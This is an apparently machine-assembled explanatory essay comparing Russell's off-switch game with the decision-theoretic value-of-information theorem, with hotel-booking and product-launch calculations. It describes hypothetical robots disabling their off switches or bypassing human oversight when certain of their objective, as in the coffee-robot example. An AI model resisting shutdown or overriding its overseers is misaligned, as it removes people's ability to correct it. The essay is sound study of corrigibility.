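# Is a machine's incentive to defer under uncertainty about its objective new, or is it the value of information?

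## What does Russell propose, and what is the value of information?

Designers of artificial intelligence usually give a machine an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes instead building machines that pursue human preferences but stay uncertain what those preferences are. He argues that this uncertainty gives them a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

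The value of information is a much older idea from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. It measures how much a decision-maker's expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) rises if they receive a given piece of information before choosing. An elementary theorem shows that this amount is never negative when the information is free.

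In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, connected the two ideas. They modelled a robot that can leave its off switch working or disable it, and they called the robot's reason for leaving it working "exactly analogous" to the theorem. If they are right, the theorem's guarantee applies, under the theorem's conditions, to the incentive to defer, which means proposing an action and letting the human's decision stand.

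### The fixed objective and Russell's alternative

Russell calls the usual practice in AI the standard model. *Human Compatible* (2019) says the field defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Neighbouring fields work the same way: control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards.

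This works well in chess, where the goal is easy to state. Elsewhere people can seldom write down everything they care about. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really have. Russell's modern example is the social media recommendation algorithm, which is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by making users' tastes more extreme, and so easier to predict. In the book he blames such algorithms for a good deal of recent political history. In the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he suggests only that the effect may contribute to polarization, which is a safer claim and enough to support the argument.

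A badly chosen objective would be less worrying if people could always stop the machine, but a fixed objective also gives the machine a reason to keep itself running. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2008 that staying in operation helps achieve almost any goal. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only objective is to bring its owner coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the delivery, doing so raises the chance that the coffee arrives from 95% to 100%. Nothing in the objective counts against this, so a robot that maximizes the chance of coffee disables the switch.

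The coffee robot needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown. It is a counterexample to the view, held by some commentators, that a machine would resist only if its programmers gave it a drive for self-preservation. The argument does assume that the machine is capable enough to foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it.

Against the standard model Russell sets three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
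2. At the start it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it can learn about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote of "human values" where he now writes of preferences, and added that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should act so that the owner gets coffee, he explained, rather than come to want coffee itself. Its objective is always to satisfy the human's preferences as well as it can, and it is uncertain only about what those preferences are. Russell and his colleagues formalized this as an assistance game, in which the human and the machine share one payoff, the human's, and the machine does not fully know it.

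The proposal is still a research programme. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to fellow safety researchers, Russell (2024) reported progress on assistance games in the video game Minecraft, but said that such machines were some distance from replacing ChatGPT. He also said that large language models do not fit the standard model, because developers train them to imitate people instead of giving them a fixed objective. This did not reassure him, because he expects these models to pick up human goals in the process and pursue them on their own account.

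Uncertainty about the objective does not by itself make a machine cautious. Suppose a robot gives 70% probability to its owner wanting coffee and 30% to the owner wanting tea, that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that the robot can find out nothing more. It will bring coffee. So will a robot that is certain of a single objective on which coffee scores 0.7 and tea 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, as is well known, a machine that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace the possible rewards with their probability-weighted average and act exactly as before.

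Replacing an uncertain objective with its average is harmless only when no more evidence can arrive. If the uncertain robot can first ask which drink its owner wants, it brings the right one every time and scores 1 instead of 0.7. The robot with the averaged objective has no use for the answer. So uncertainty alone cannot produce the deference Russell wants. The machine must also be able to receive more information about human preferences, and decision theorists have a standard way to calculate what such information is worth.

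### What information is worth

A decision problem, roughly as the statistician Leonard Savage set it up in 1954, has four ingredients: actions, states, a prior and a utility function. The actions are the options open to the decision-maker, and the states are the ways the world might be, which the decision-maker cannot control. The prior is the probability the decision-maker gives each state before seeing any new evidence. The utility function measures how good the outcome of each action would be in each state. An action's expected utility is its average utility across the states, weighted by their probabilities. On this account, a rational decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility.

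Suppose a firm must decide whether to launch a product. Launching has a utility of +100 if the product succeeds and −60 if it fails, and not launching has a utility of 0. The firm thinks success and failure are equally likely, so launching has an expected utility of ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20. The firm launches because 20 is greater than 0.

Now suppose the firm can learn whether the product will succeed before deciding whether to launch it. Teachers of decision analysis often describe the source of this information as a clairvoyant, an expert who is always correct, as in the University of Illinois' engineering course *ECE 307*. Half the time the clairvoyant predicts success, and the firm launches and gets 100. The other half the clairvoyant predicts failure, and the firm stays out and gets 0. Before hearing the prediction, the firm can therefore expect ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The expected value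 of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference between this 50 and the 20 it can expect without the information, which is 30. No other information about the product's success can be worth more, because perfect information already lets the firm choose the best action in every state.

Real sources of information are sometimes wrong. Suppose a market test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the product is good or bad. Half of all tests will be favourable. After a favourable result, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, raises the probability of success from 50% to a revised probability, or posterior, of 80%. Launching is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After an unfavourable result, the posterior is 20%, launching is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, and the firm doesn't launch. Deciding with the test is therefore worth ½ × 68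 + ½ × 0 = 34, and the test is worth 14.

The same sums for tests of other accuracies come out like this:

| Accuracy of the test | Launching after a favourable result | Launching after an unfavourable result | Deciding with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 52 | −12 | 26 | 6 |
| 80% | 68 | −28 | 34 | 14 |
| 90% | 84 | −44 | 42 | 22 |
| 100% | 100 | −60 | 50 | 30 |

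The 60% test moves the probability of success up to 60% or down to 40%, but it is worth nothing to the firm. Launching has a positive expected utility even after bad news, so the firm launches either way. In this theory, information has value only if it might change a decision. For this firm, that requires a test more than 62.5% accurate.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

No value in the last column is negative, and none could be. According to the theorem, if a decision-maker can make a free observation before acting, observing and then choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away.

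The proof takes a few lines. Write *a* for an action, *s* for a state and *e* for a possible result of the observation. P(s) is the prior, P(e | s) is the chance of result *e* when the state is *s*, and U(a, s) is the utility. Choosing straight away is worth

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

In any state some result must occur, so the chances P(e | s) add up to 1 over all the results. Putting them in therefore changes nothing:

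maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s).

Observing first is worth the average, over the possible results, of the best the decision-maker can do after each of them:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

By Bayes' rule P(e) P(s | e) equals P(s) P(e | s), so this is the same as

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s).

The second and fourth expressions contain the same terms and differ only in whether the decision-maker picks one action for all the results or a separate action for each. Let *b* be the action that is best in advance. It is still available after every result, so the best action after each result does at least as well as *b*. Summing over the results shows that observing first is worth at least as much as choosing *b* now.

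With the 80% test, a launch contributes 34 to the firm's expected utility through the favourable result and −14 through the unfavourable one, which add up to the original 20. By launching only if the result is favourable, the firm keeps the 34 and avoids the −14. The gain from a test is zero only when one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result, as with the 60% test.

The argument can also be drawn as a graph of the expected utility of the firm's best action against the probability of success. The curve is flat at 0 up to a probability of 37.5%, then climbs to 100, so it bends upwards. A test replaces the firm's 50% with a posterior of 20% or 80%, which average out to 50%. A straight line between the points on the curve at 20% and 80% has a height of 34 at 50%, where the curve has a height of 20. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey drew such a diagram in the 1920s,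 and Skyrms reproduces it in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990).

Ramsey's proof, the first of many, filled two manuscript pages that he left unpublished. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, about a gambler who places a series of bets with more or less information. Torsell (2024) argues in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that later writers overlooked her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds David Blackwell, who compared the informativeness of experiments in 1951, and Ronald Howard, who brought information value into engineering decisions in 1966. Savage proved the theorem in his *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of taking a sample in 1961.

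Philosophers mostly credit I. J. Good, for a three-page note of 1967. Good was answering a puzzle from A. J. Ayer: if a bettor's probability for a horse is correct relative to little evidence, and another is correct relative to much, why prefer the second? Because, Good replied, acting on it has at least as high an expected utility. (This is the same Good whom Russell quotes for a 1965 warning about an "intelligence explosion" in self-improving machines.)

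Skyrms shows that the theorem holds with almost no assumptions about the structure of the evidence, provided the decision-maker regards the coming change of mind as genuine learning. This matters here because the proof assumes that evidence arrives as one result from a known list, and evidence about what people want rarely does. For the change to count as learning, today's probability for a claim, given that tomorrow's will be 80%, must also be 80%. Ulysses does not meet this condition. He expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless, but he does not regard his being persuaded as evidence that they are. So he arranges not to hear the song, and not to be able to act on it if he does.

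### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms spells out the proof's requirements, and Neth asks whether machines would meet them. Five of these requirements matter here.

1. **Learning is free.** The observation costs no money, time or effort. If it does have a cost, the decision-maker has to set that against the gain: the firm should accept the 80% test at any price below 14 and refuse it at any price above.

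2. **Learning changes neither the options nor the utilities.** After the observation the decision-maker faces the same actions, with the same utilities in each state, as before. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

3. **The decision-maker does not shape the evidence.** The chance of each result in each state is a given part of the problem, and observing does not alter the state. A firm that fills its test panel with loyal customers has changed those chances, and its test no longer has the accuracy that went into the sums.

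4. **The decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is sure of updating by Bayes' rule.** It must also be sure of choosing the best action afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst action on offer. Both have reason to turn the experiment down. So, Neth argues, may a decision-maker that merely has some doubt about its own updating, or one that follows a different decision rule and gives extra weight to the worst cases.

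5. **The decision-maker's own prior measures the gain.** The theorem promises an improvement on average, as the decision-maker sees things beforehand. In a particular case information can do harm: one good product in five fails the 80% test, and the firm then forgoes 100. It can even do harm on average in the eyes of somebody better informed. Suppose an outsider knows that the product has a 95% chance of success. Without the test the firm launches, which by the outsider's reckoning is worth 92. With the test it launches only after a favourable result, and that is worth 75.4. The firm counts the test as a gain of 14 and the outsider counts it as a loss of 16.6, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

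## How does the off-switch game produce a reason to defer?

In the off-switch game, a robot makes the decision, and the evidence it can collect is a person's choice about whether to switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the game had two origins. The first was that when Russell gave talks about the risks of advanced AI, the idea that people could simply turn a machine off kept coming up. Russell's group thought the point about incentives was fairly clear, but others did not recognise it, so the group decided to show it mathematically. The second was *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues (a corrigible machine accepts correction or shutdown and does not work against it). They looked for a way to change a machine's utility function so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before, but at best they could make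 it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors wanted a robot that would prefer to leave the switch working.

### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has an action in mind, and the action has some utility U for the human. The human knows U but cannot write down her whole utility function for the robot, so the robot has only a prior over U. As in any assistance game, both players are after the human's payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

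- **Act.** The robot carries out the action without giving the human a say, for instance by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Wait.** The robot announces the action and leaves the switch working. If the human lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.

| Robot's move | If the human would press the switch | If the human would let it proceed |
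|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zero is only a choice of scale: U measures how much better or worse the action is than a shutdown.

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether the human gets to use the switch. Filan asked why the human doesn't just turn the robot off. Hadfield-Menell answered that the model was meant to measure the robot's incentive to bypass oversight, so it had to include an option with no oversight. A very capable machine might have many ways to keep people away from its switch, and the game treats them all as one move with no penalty to the robot.

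Now let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the action proceed when its utility is U. Waiting yields U if she does and 0 if she doesn't, so by the robot's reckoning it is worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. Without waiting, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as the difference between waiting and the better of these alternatives:

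Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot waits when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, the robot acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if E[U] is negative.

### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the game with Harriet and her robot assistant, Robbie. Robbie can book Harriet into an expensive hotel but is unsure how much she will like it at the price. As far as Robbie can tell, the net value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60.

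Booking at once is worth 10, the average of that range. Dropping the booking is worth 0. If Robbie explains the plan and waits, there is a 60% chance that Harriet approves, in which case the value is between 0 and 60 and averages 30. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which gives 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

The expected gain of 8 from waiting comes entirely from bookings Harriet would dislike. If she likes the hotel, waiting and acting lead to the same booking. If she dislikes it, waiting saves her an average of 20. Robbie puts the probability of that at 40%, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

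Moving the range up or down changes the incentive:

| Value of the hotel to Harriet | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −50 to +50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to +100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The incentive to ask is largest when Robbie has no idea whether to book. With a range of −60 to +40, Robbie would drop the booking if it had to decide alone, and asking is worth 8 because it lets Robbie book the hotels that Harriet would enjoy. Neth works out the range of −10 to +90, where Robbie is 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Robbie still does better by asking, but only by half a point.

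Russell then subtracts value for taking up Harriet's time, so Robbie will bother her only if it is unsure enough. If an interruption takes away 1 point, the Robbie with the range of −40 to +60 still asks, but the Robbie with the range of −10 to +90 books without asking because asking would gain only half a point. Russell thinks this is as it should be, because someone who is grumpy about interruptions shouldn't be too surprised if her robot occasionally does things she doesn't like.

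### Why waiting is never worse if the human never errs

A rational human, in this game, lets the action proceed if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. So π(U) is always 1 or 0, and π(U)U is the larger of U and 0. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues says that with such a human

- Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes about U, and
- Δ is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to its being below zero.

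To prove it, start with any single value of U. The larger of U and 0 is at least as big as U, and it is at least as big as 0. This holds for every value, so it holds for the averages too:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand sides are the values of acting and of switching off, so waiting is at least as good as either.

Waiting beats acting by the expected losses it avoids, P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. It beats switching off by the expected benefits it keeps, P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is positive if the action might be good and might be bad. In the hotel example the amounts are 8 and 18, so Δ is 8.

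Russell gives a version of this proof in an endnote. He writes the value of acting as an integral over all possible values of U and splits it at zero. The value of deferring is the same integral with the negative part replaced by zero, so it cannot be smaller.

The proof holds for any shape of belief and does not require the robot to be modest about its own judgement. A robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good still prefers to wait, provided waiting is free and it trusts the human never to make a mistake. The strength of this preference, Δ, does depend on the belief. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for normally distributed beliefs (bell curves), it grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero in either direction.

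### A robot that is certain

The paper's Corollary 1 covers a robot that knows U exactly, so its incentive to defer is π(U)U − max(U, 0), with no averaging over U. If the action is good, this equals −U(1 − π(U)), the expected loss from the human wrongly stopping it. If the action is bad, it equals Uπ(U), the expected loss from her wrongly allowing it. The incentive is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if she makes no mistakes.

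So a robot that is certain never has a positive reason to wait. It is indifferent if the human is perfectly rational, and otherwise it prefers to decide for itself. Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10, and Harriet turns down a good hotel one time in a hundred. Waiting is then worth 9.9 and booking is worth 10, so Robbie books, for the same reason that the coffee robot disables its switch.

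The relevant certainty is about U, the value of this action, and a robot can be uncertain about U even when it knows everyone's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the human may have information about the world that the robot lacks. Suppose Robbie knows exactly what Harriet looks for in a hotel but not that she has moved her meeting to another city. Robbie is then unsure what the booking is worth to her, but she knows, so Theorem 1 still applies.

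### A coin in place of the human

Suppose that a weighted coin, instead of Harriet, determines whether the booking goes ahead. It comes up "yes" 60% of the time, which is how often Robbie expects Harriet to say yes. But the coin is equally likely to come up "yes" for good and bad hotels, so the bookings that go ahead are still worth 10 on average. Waiting for the coin is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the average of 10 that Robbie can get by booking at once.

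If the switch is pressed at random and the action survives with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it can't beat the better of them. It can tie only when p is 0 or 1 or E[U] is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare these ties to the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell attributed the difference between the papers to the role of the human. The model in *Corrigibility* contains no person whose behaviour the machine could observe to learn more about its utility function.

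Harriet's decision is worth 18 to Robbie and the coin's is worth 6, although both say yes equally often. The gap of 12 is the covariance between permission and utility, a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any belief and any human,

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U).

A robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure whether its action is bad and expects the human to press the switch mainly when it is. If the robot instead regards the switch as a hazard like lightning, unrelated to whether the action is bad, the covariance is zero and the robot has a reason to protect itself. The covariance is also zero if U can take only one value, which is why the robot's uncertainty is necessary.

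### Humans who make mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who is noisily rational, meaning that she usually picks the better option and errs less often when an error would cost more. Their formula for the chance that she lets the action proceed is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, her decision approaches a fair coin toss. Whatever β is, she has a 50% chance of approving an action worth exactly 0.

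A simplified version of the hotel example shows how quickly Harriet's mistakes reduce the incentive to defer. Suppose the hotel is worth +30 with probability 60% or −20 with probability 40%. If Harriet never errs, acting is still worth 10 and waiting is still worth 18.

| β | Chance she refuses a good hotel | Chance she accepts a bad one | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 18 | 8 |
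| 10 | 5% | 12% | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 27% | 34% | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 35% | 40% | 8.4 | −1.6 |

Robbie stops deferring when β passes about 33. At that point Harriet is wrong about roughly three hotels in ten, so it takes a fairly high error rate to remove Robbie's incentive to defer here. A much lower rate would be enough if Robbie were more confident to begin with.

Theorem 2 gives a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

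Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would act on its own, and the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off, and she corrects it by letting the action proceed.

The term |μ| Pr(correction) is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. It believes its best guess is better than the alternative by |μ|, so it gives up that amount each time someone overrules it. This term always counts against waiting, and it grows with the robot's confidence in its guess.

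The term σ² E[π′(U)] is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U. Here π′(U) is the slope of the human's policy, the rate at which the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The average slope roughly measures how well her decisions follow her interests, and the variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is about U. Multiplying them makes sense because her judgement is useful only to the extent that the robot lacks it. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the robot should not wait, no matter how uncertain it is.

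The slope for the noisily rational human is π(U)(1 − π(U))/β, which can be small for two reasons. If β is large, her decisions depend little on U. If π(U) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every action the robot thinks possible, she gives almost the same answer every time, and the robot learns little by asking.

For a normal distribution, the covariance in the formula above, Cov(π(U), U), equals σ² E[π′(U)] by Stein's lemma. Waiting is therefore worth μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, so waiting gains σ² E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]). If μ is negative, the alternative to waiting is worth 0, so waiting gains σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| E[π(U)]. In both cases, the amount subtracted is |μ| times the chance of a correction. The covariance version also holds for Russell's original hotel example, where the belief is not normal. There the covariance is 12, |μ| is 10 and the chance of a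 correction is 40%, so waiting gains 12 − 4 = 8.

When μ is zero, the correction term disappears and waiting is the robot's best choice with any noisily rational human, because a robot with no preference between acting and switching off loses nothing by following even slightly informative advice.

At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its objective, which is to drive there safely. The toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly. In the formula, σ² is small, the slope is nearly flat and μ is well above zero, so Δ is negative. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Russell's version has a naughty two-year-old in the car on a freeway.

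The car is right not to defer to a toddler, but it decides this by calculating that its passenger's judgement is worse than its own. If it wrongly rated a competent adult as a toddler, it would not defer to the adult either. Filan raised a similar worry with Hadfield-Menell. He called this behaviour calculated deference and thought it might be brittle if the machine was wrong about what he wanted. He hoped for a machine that does what he wants even when it thinks the idea is bad. Hadfield-Menell replied that the choice depends on how well the designers have identified what matters for the decision. If they have done this well, as he thought they roughly might for a self-driving car, calculated deference is what they want. If they have not, the machine should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

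### Other beliefs and other mistakes

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that assuming a normally distributed belief about U and a noisily rational human is convenient but often not natural. They instead let the robot have any belief about U and describe the human only by how often she decides correctly.

Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, so Wängberg and colleagues represent the human's mistakes as the choices of a rational player whose aims vary. The human has only two options, so a mistake means choosing the worse one. Someone who chooses correctly with probability *p* therefore behaves just like a rational player who has the human's real utility function with probability *p* and its exact reverse otherwise. A chance move at the start of the game determines which utility function the player has, and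 the robot cannot see the result.

The calculation then needs only five numbers. Write *g* for the probability that the action is good, *G* for its average benefit if it is good, and *L* for its average harm if it is bad. Write *r* for the chance that the human decides correctly about a good action, and *q* for the chance that she decides correctly about a bad one. Waiting is worth

g × r × G − (1 − g) × (1 − q) × L.

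(The theorem as printed has *q* where it should have 1 − *q*, but the proof has it right.) Acting is better than waiting when

g × (1 − r) × G > (1 − g) × q × L,

that is, when the benefits she would wrongly block outweigh the harms she would rightly prevent. With Russell's hotel, *g* × *G* is 18 and (1 − *g*) × *L* is 8. If Harriet is equally reliable about good and bad hotels, Robbie should wait for her answer as long as she is right more than 69% of the time.

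Wängberg and colleagues conclude that these five numbers determine the robot's choice for any belief and any kind of irrationality. This is right for beliefs, but it holds for irrationality only if the human's chance of error depends on whether the action is good or bad, and not on how good or bad it is. Suppose good hotels are worth 10 or 50, equally often, and Harriet is right about 75% of them. If she makes all her mistakes on the hotels worth 10, a good hotel yields 27.5 on average when Robbie waits. If she makes them all on the hotels worth 50, the average is 17.5. The formula gives 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 in both cases.

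The five-number rule undervalues waiting for a noisily rational human, whose mistakes fall mostly on actions that matter little, and overvalues waiting for someone who panics when the stakes are high. The original definition of Δ avoids both errors because it averages π(U)U over every value of U and allows any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues contribute a quick rule for cases where a designer knows only how often people get such decisions right.

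### What extra uncertainty costs

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this with a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the action, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of how much this customer values it. She can make the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is, so the robot stays unsure for longer than its evidence warrants.

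In their calculations, this does strengthen the incentive to wait. But the robot produces the most value for the customer when it is as uncertain as it would be after applying Bayes' rule correctly. Uncertainty beyond that level makes it defer more and produce less value.

The loss can occur only if the human makes mistakes or the robot has more than one action to choose from, so it does not follow from Theorem 1. If the human never errs and the robot has a single action, waiting gives her the larger of U and 0. No robot could do better with that action, so exaggerated doubt about it does no harm.

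Suppose Robbie's evidence supports a range of −10 to +90, and Harriet judges 90% of hotels correctly, whether they are good or bad. Booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 36.4, so Robbie should book. If its designer widens the range, making it −60 to +140, the average is still 40, but Robbie now calculates that waiting is worth 43.2. It therefore waits, and Harriet gets 36.4 on average instead of 40. The designer may accept this loss to get a robot that leaves its switch alone.

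The designer must also tell the robot how error-prone people are, and a wrong estimate causes similar trouble. The robot will defer when it shouldn't if it overrates human judgement, and bypass people who were right if it underrates them. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that overrating people seemed the better mistake, but he was not sure, since handing control to somebody who then makes a mistake can also do harm.

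Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare robots with one, four and eight possible actions, and the more actions there are, the more value the designer gives up for the same incentive to defer. The robot has to choose an action to propose before the human can judge it, so it needs to know something about her preferences. If Robbie has eight hotels to choose from and ignores most of its evidence about Harriet's tastes, it may well propose one she dislikes. She can stop the booking, but pressing the switch does not tell Robbie which of the other seven she wanted.

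## Is the off-switch theorem the value-of-information theorem under another name?

If the human never errs, the off-switch theorem is the value-of-information theorem under another name. The robot's incentive to defer then equals the expected value of perfect information, so substituting one for the other in the value-of-information theorem gives the first theorem of the off-switch game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proved the off-switch theorem, called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the value-of-information theorem and added that the human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U. Russell, one of those colleagues, wrote "cf non-negative value of information" directly under the off-switch theorem in his January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, he called it a "direct analog". But an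 analogy can be loose, and none of these remarks includes a part-by-part comparison of the two problems.

### The two problems side by side

| Decision problem | Off-switch game |
|---|---|
| Actions | Act, or switch off |
| Unknown state | U, the value of the action to the human |
| Prior | The robot's belief about U |
| Utility of each action in each state | U for acting, 0 for switching off |
| Observation | The human's choice to permit or stop the action |
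| Chance of each result in each state | π(U) for permission, 1 − π(U) for a stop |
| Value of choosing straight away | max(E[U], 0) |
| Value of observing first | Value of waiting |
| Value of the information | Δ |

Most of these rows only rename terms, but the one about waiting needs an argument. In the classical problem, the decision-maker sees the result and then picks an action, whereas in the game the human picks. Neth calls the analogy imperfect because a robot that defers cannot book the hotel anyway after the human says "no".

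Neth also notes that this makes no difference in the original game. If the human never errs, "yes" means that U is at least zero, so a robot free to choose would act. "No" means that U is negative, so it would switch itself off. Either way it would do what she chose. Waiting is therefore worth exactly what observing first is worth:

P(yes) × E[U | yes] + P(no) × 0 = E[max(U, 0)].

Perfect information is worth as much to the robot as deferring. A robot that learned the exact value of U would act if U was positive and switch itself off if U was negative, so its expected payoff would again be E[max(U, 0)]. Subtracting max(E[U], 0), the value of choosing immediately, gives the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which equals Δ, the incentive to defer.

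Robbie has only two actions to choose between, so it needs only the sign of U to choose correctly. Harriet's yes or no gives it that sign, though it contains much less information than a number would. Robbie can't tell from a "yes" whether she will love the hotel or barely tolerate it.

In Russell's hotel example, suppose a clairvoyant tells Robbie exactly what the booking is worth to Harriet, somewhere between −40 and +60. Robbie books if the number is positive and drops the plan otherwise, which yields 18 on average. Booking without this information yields 10 on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 18 − 10 = 8, which equals Robbie's incentive to wait for Harriet.

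The translation also works in reverse. The firm had to decide whether to launch a product worth +100 or −60 with even odds. If a robot instead proposes the launch to a human who knows how it will turn out, waiting is worth 50 and acting is worth 20, so Δ is 30, the same as the firm's EVPI. If the human is right 80% of the time, as the market test was, waiting is worth 34 and Δ is 14, the same as the value of the test. With a fallible human, however, the numbers agree only if the robot would choose to follow her answer anyway.

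### A formula from 1961

When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the match extends to a published formula. That formula follows from Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which Δ equals σ² times the average slope of the human's policy, minus |μ| times the chance of a correction.

A human who never errs has a policy shaped like a step. The chance of permission is 0 for every negative U, jumps to 1 at zero and stays there. The only slope is at the jump, so the average slope is the height of the robot's bell curve at zero. Write *u* for |μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between the robot's best guess and the break-even point. The height at zero is then φ(u)/σ, where φ is the standard bell curve, and multiplying by σ² gives σφ(u). The human corrects the robot whenever U falls on the other side of zero from μ. This has probability 1 − Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the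 area under the standard curve to the left of *u*. So

Δ = σφ(u) − |μ|(1 − Φ(u)) = σ[φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))].

Raiffa and Schlaifer had this formula in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They considered a choice between two actions whose payoffs are linear functions of one unknown quantity. For instance, a firm might choose between staying out of a market and entering it at a fixed cost to earn a fixed profit per unit of unknown demand. If the prior is normal, the EVPI is the difference between the two slopes, times σ, times the expression in square brackets, which they called the unit normal linear-loss integral and tabulated. In the off-switch game, one payoff is U and the other is zero, so the slopes differ by 1 and the extra factor disappears.

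For a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, *u* is 0.5, φ(u) is 0.352 and 1 − Φ(u) is 0.309. Δ is therefore 20 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 3.96. Keeping the mean at 10 and changing only the spread gives:

| Standard deviation | Chance the human stops the action | Δ, which is also the EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 40 | 40% | 11.45 |

Doubling the spread from 5 to 10 multiplies the incentive by about twenty, because at a spread of 5 the robot's mean estimate is two standard deviations above break-even, and it almost never expects to hear "no". The shape of the belief matters less. Russell's flat range from −40 to +60, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 29, gives an incentive of 8, and a bell curve with the same mean and spread gives 7.2.

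### What the robot must be unsure of

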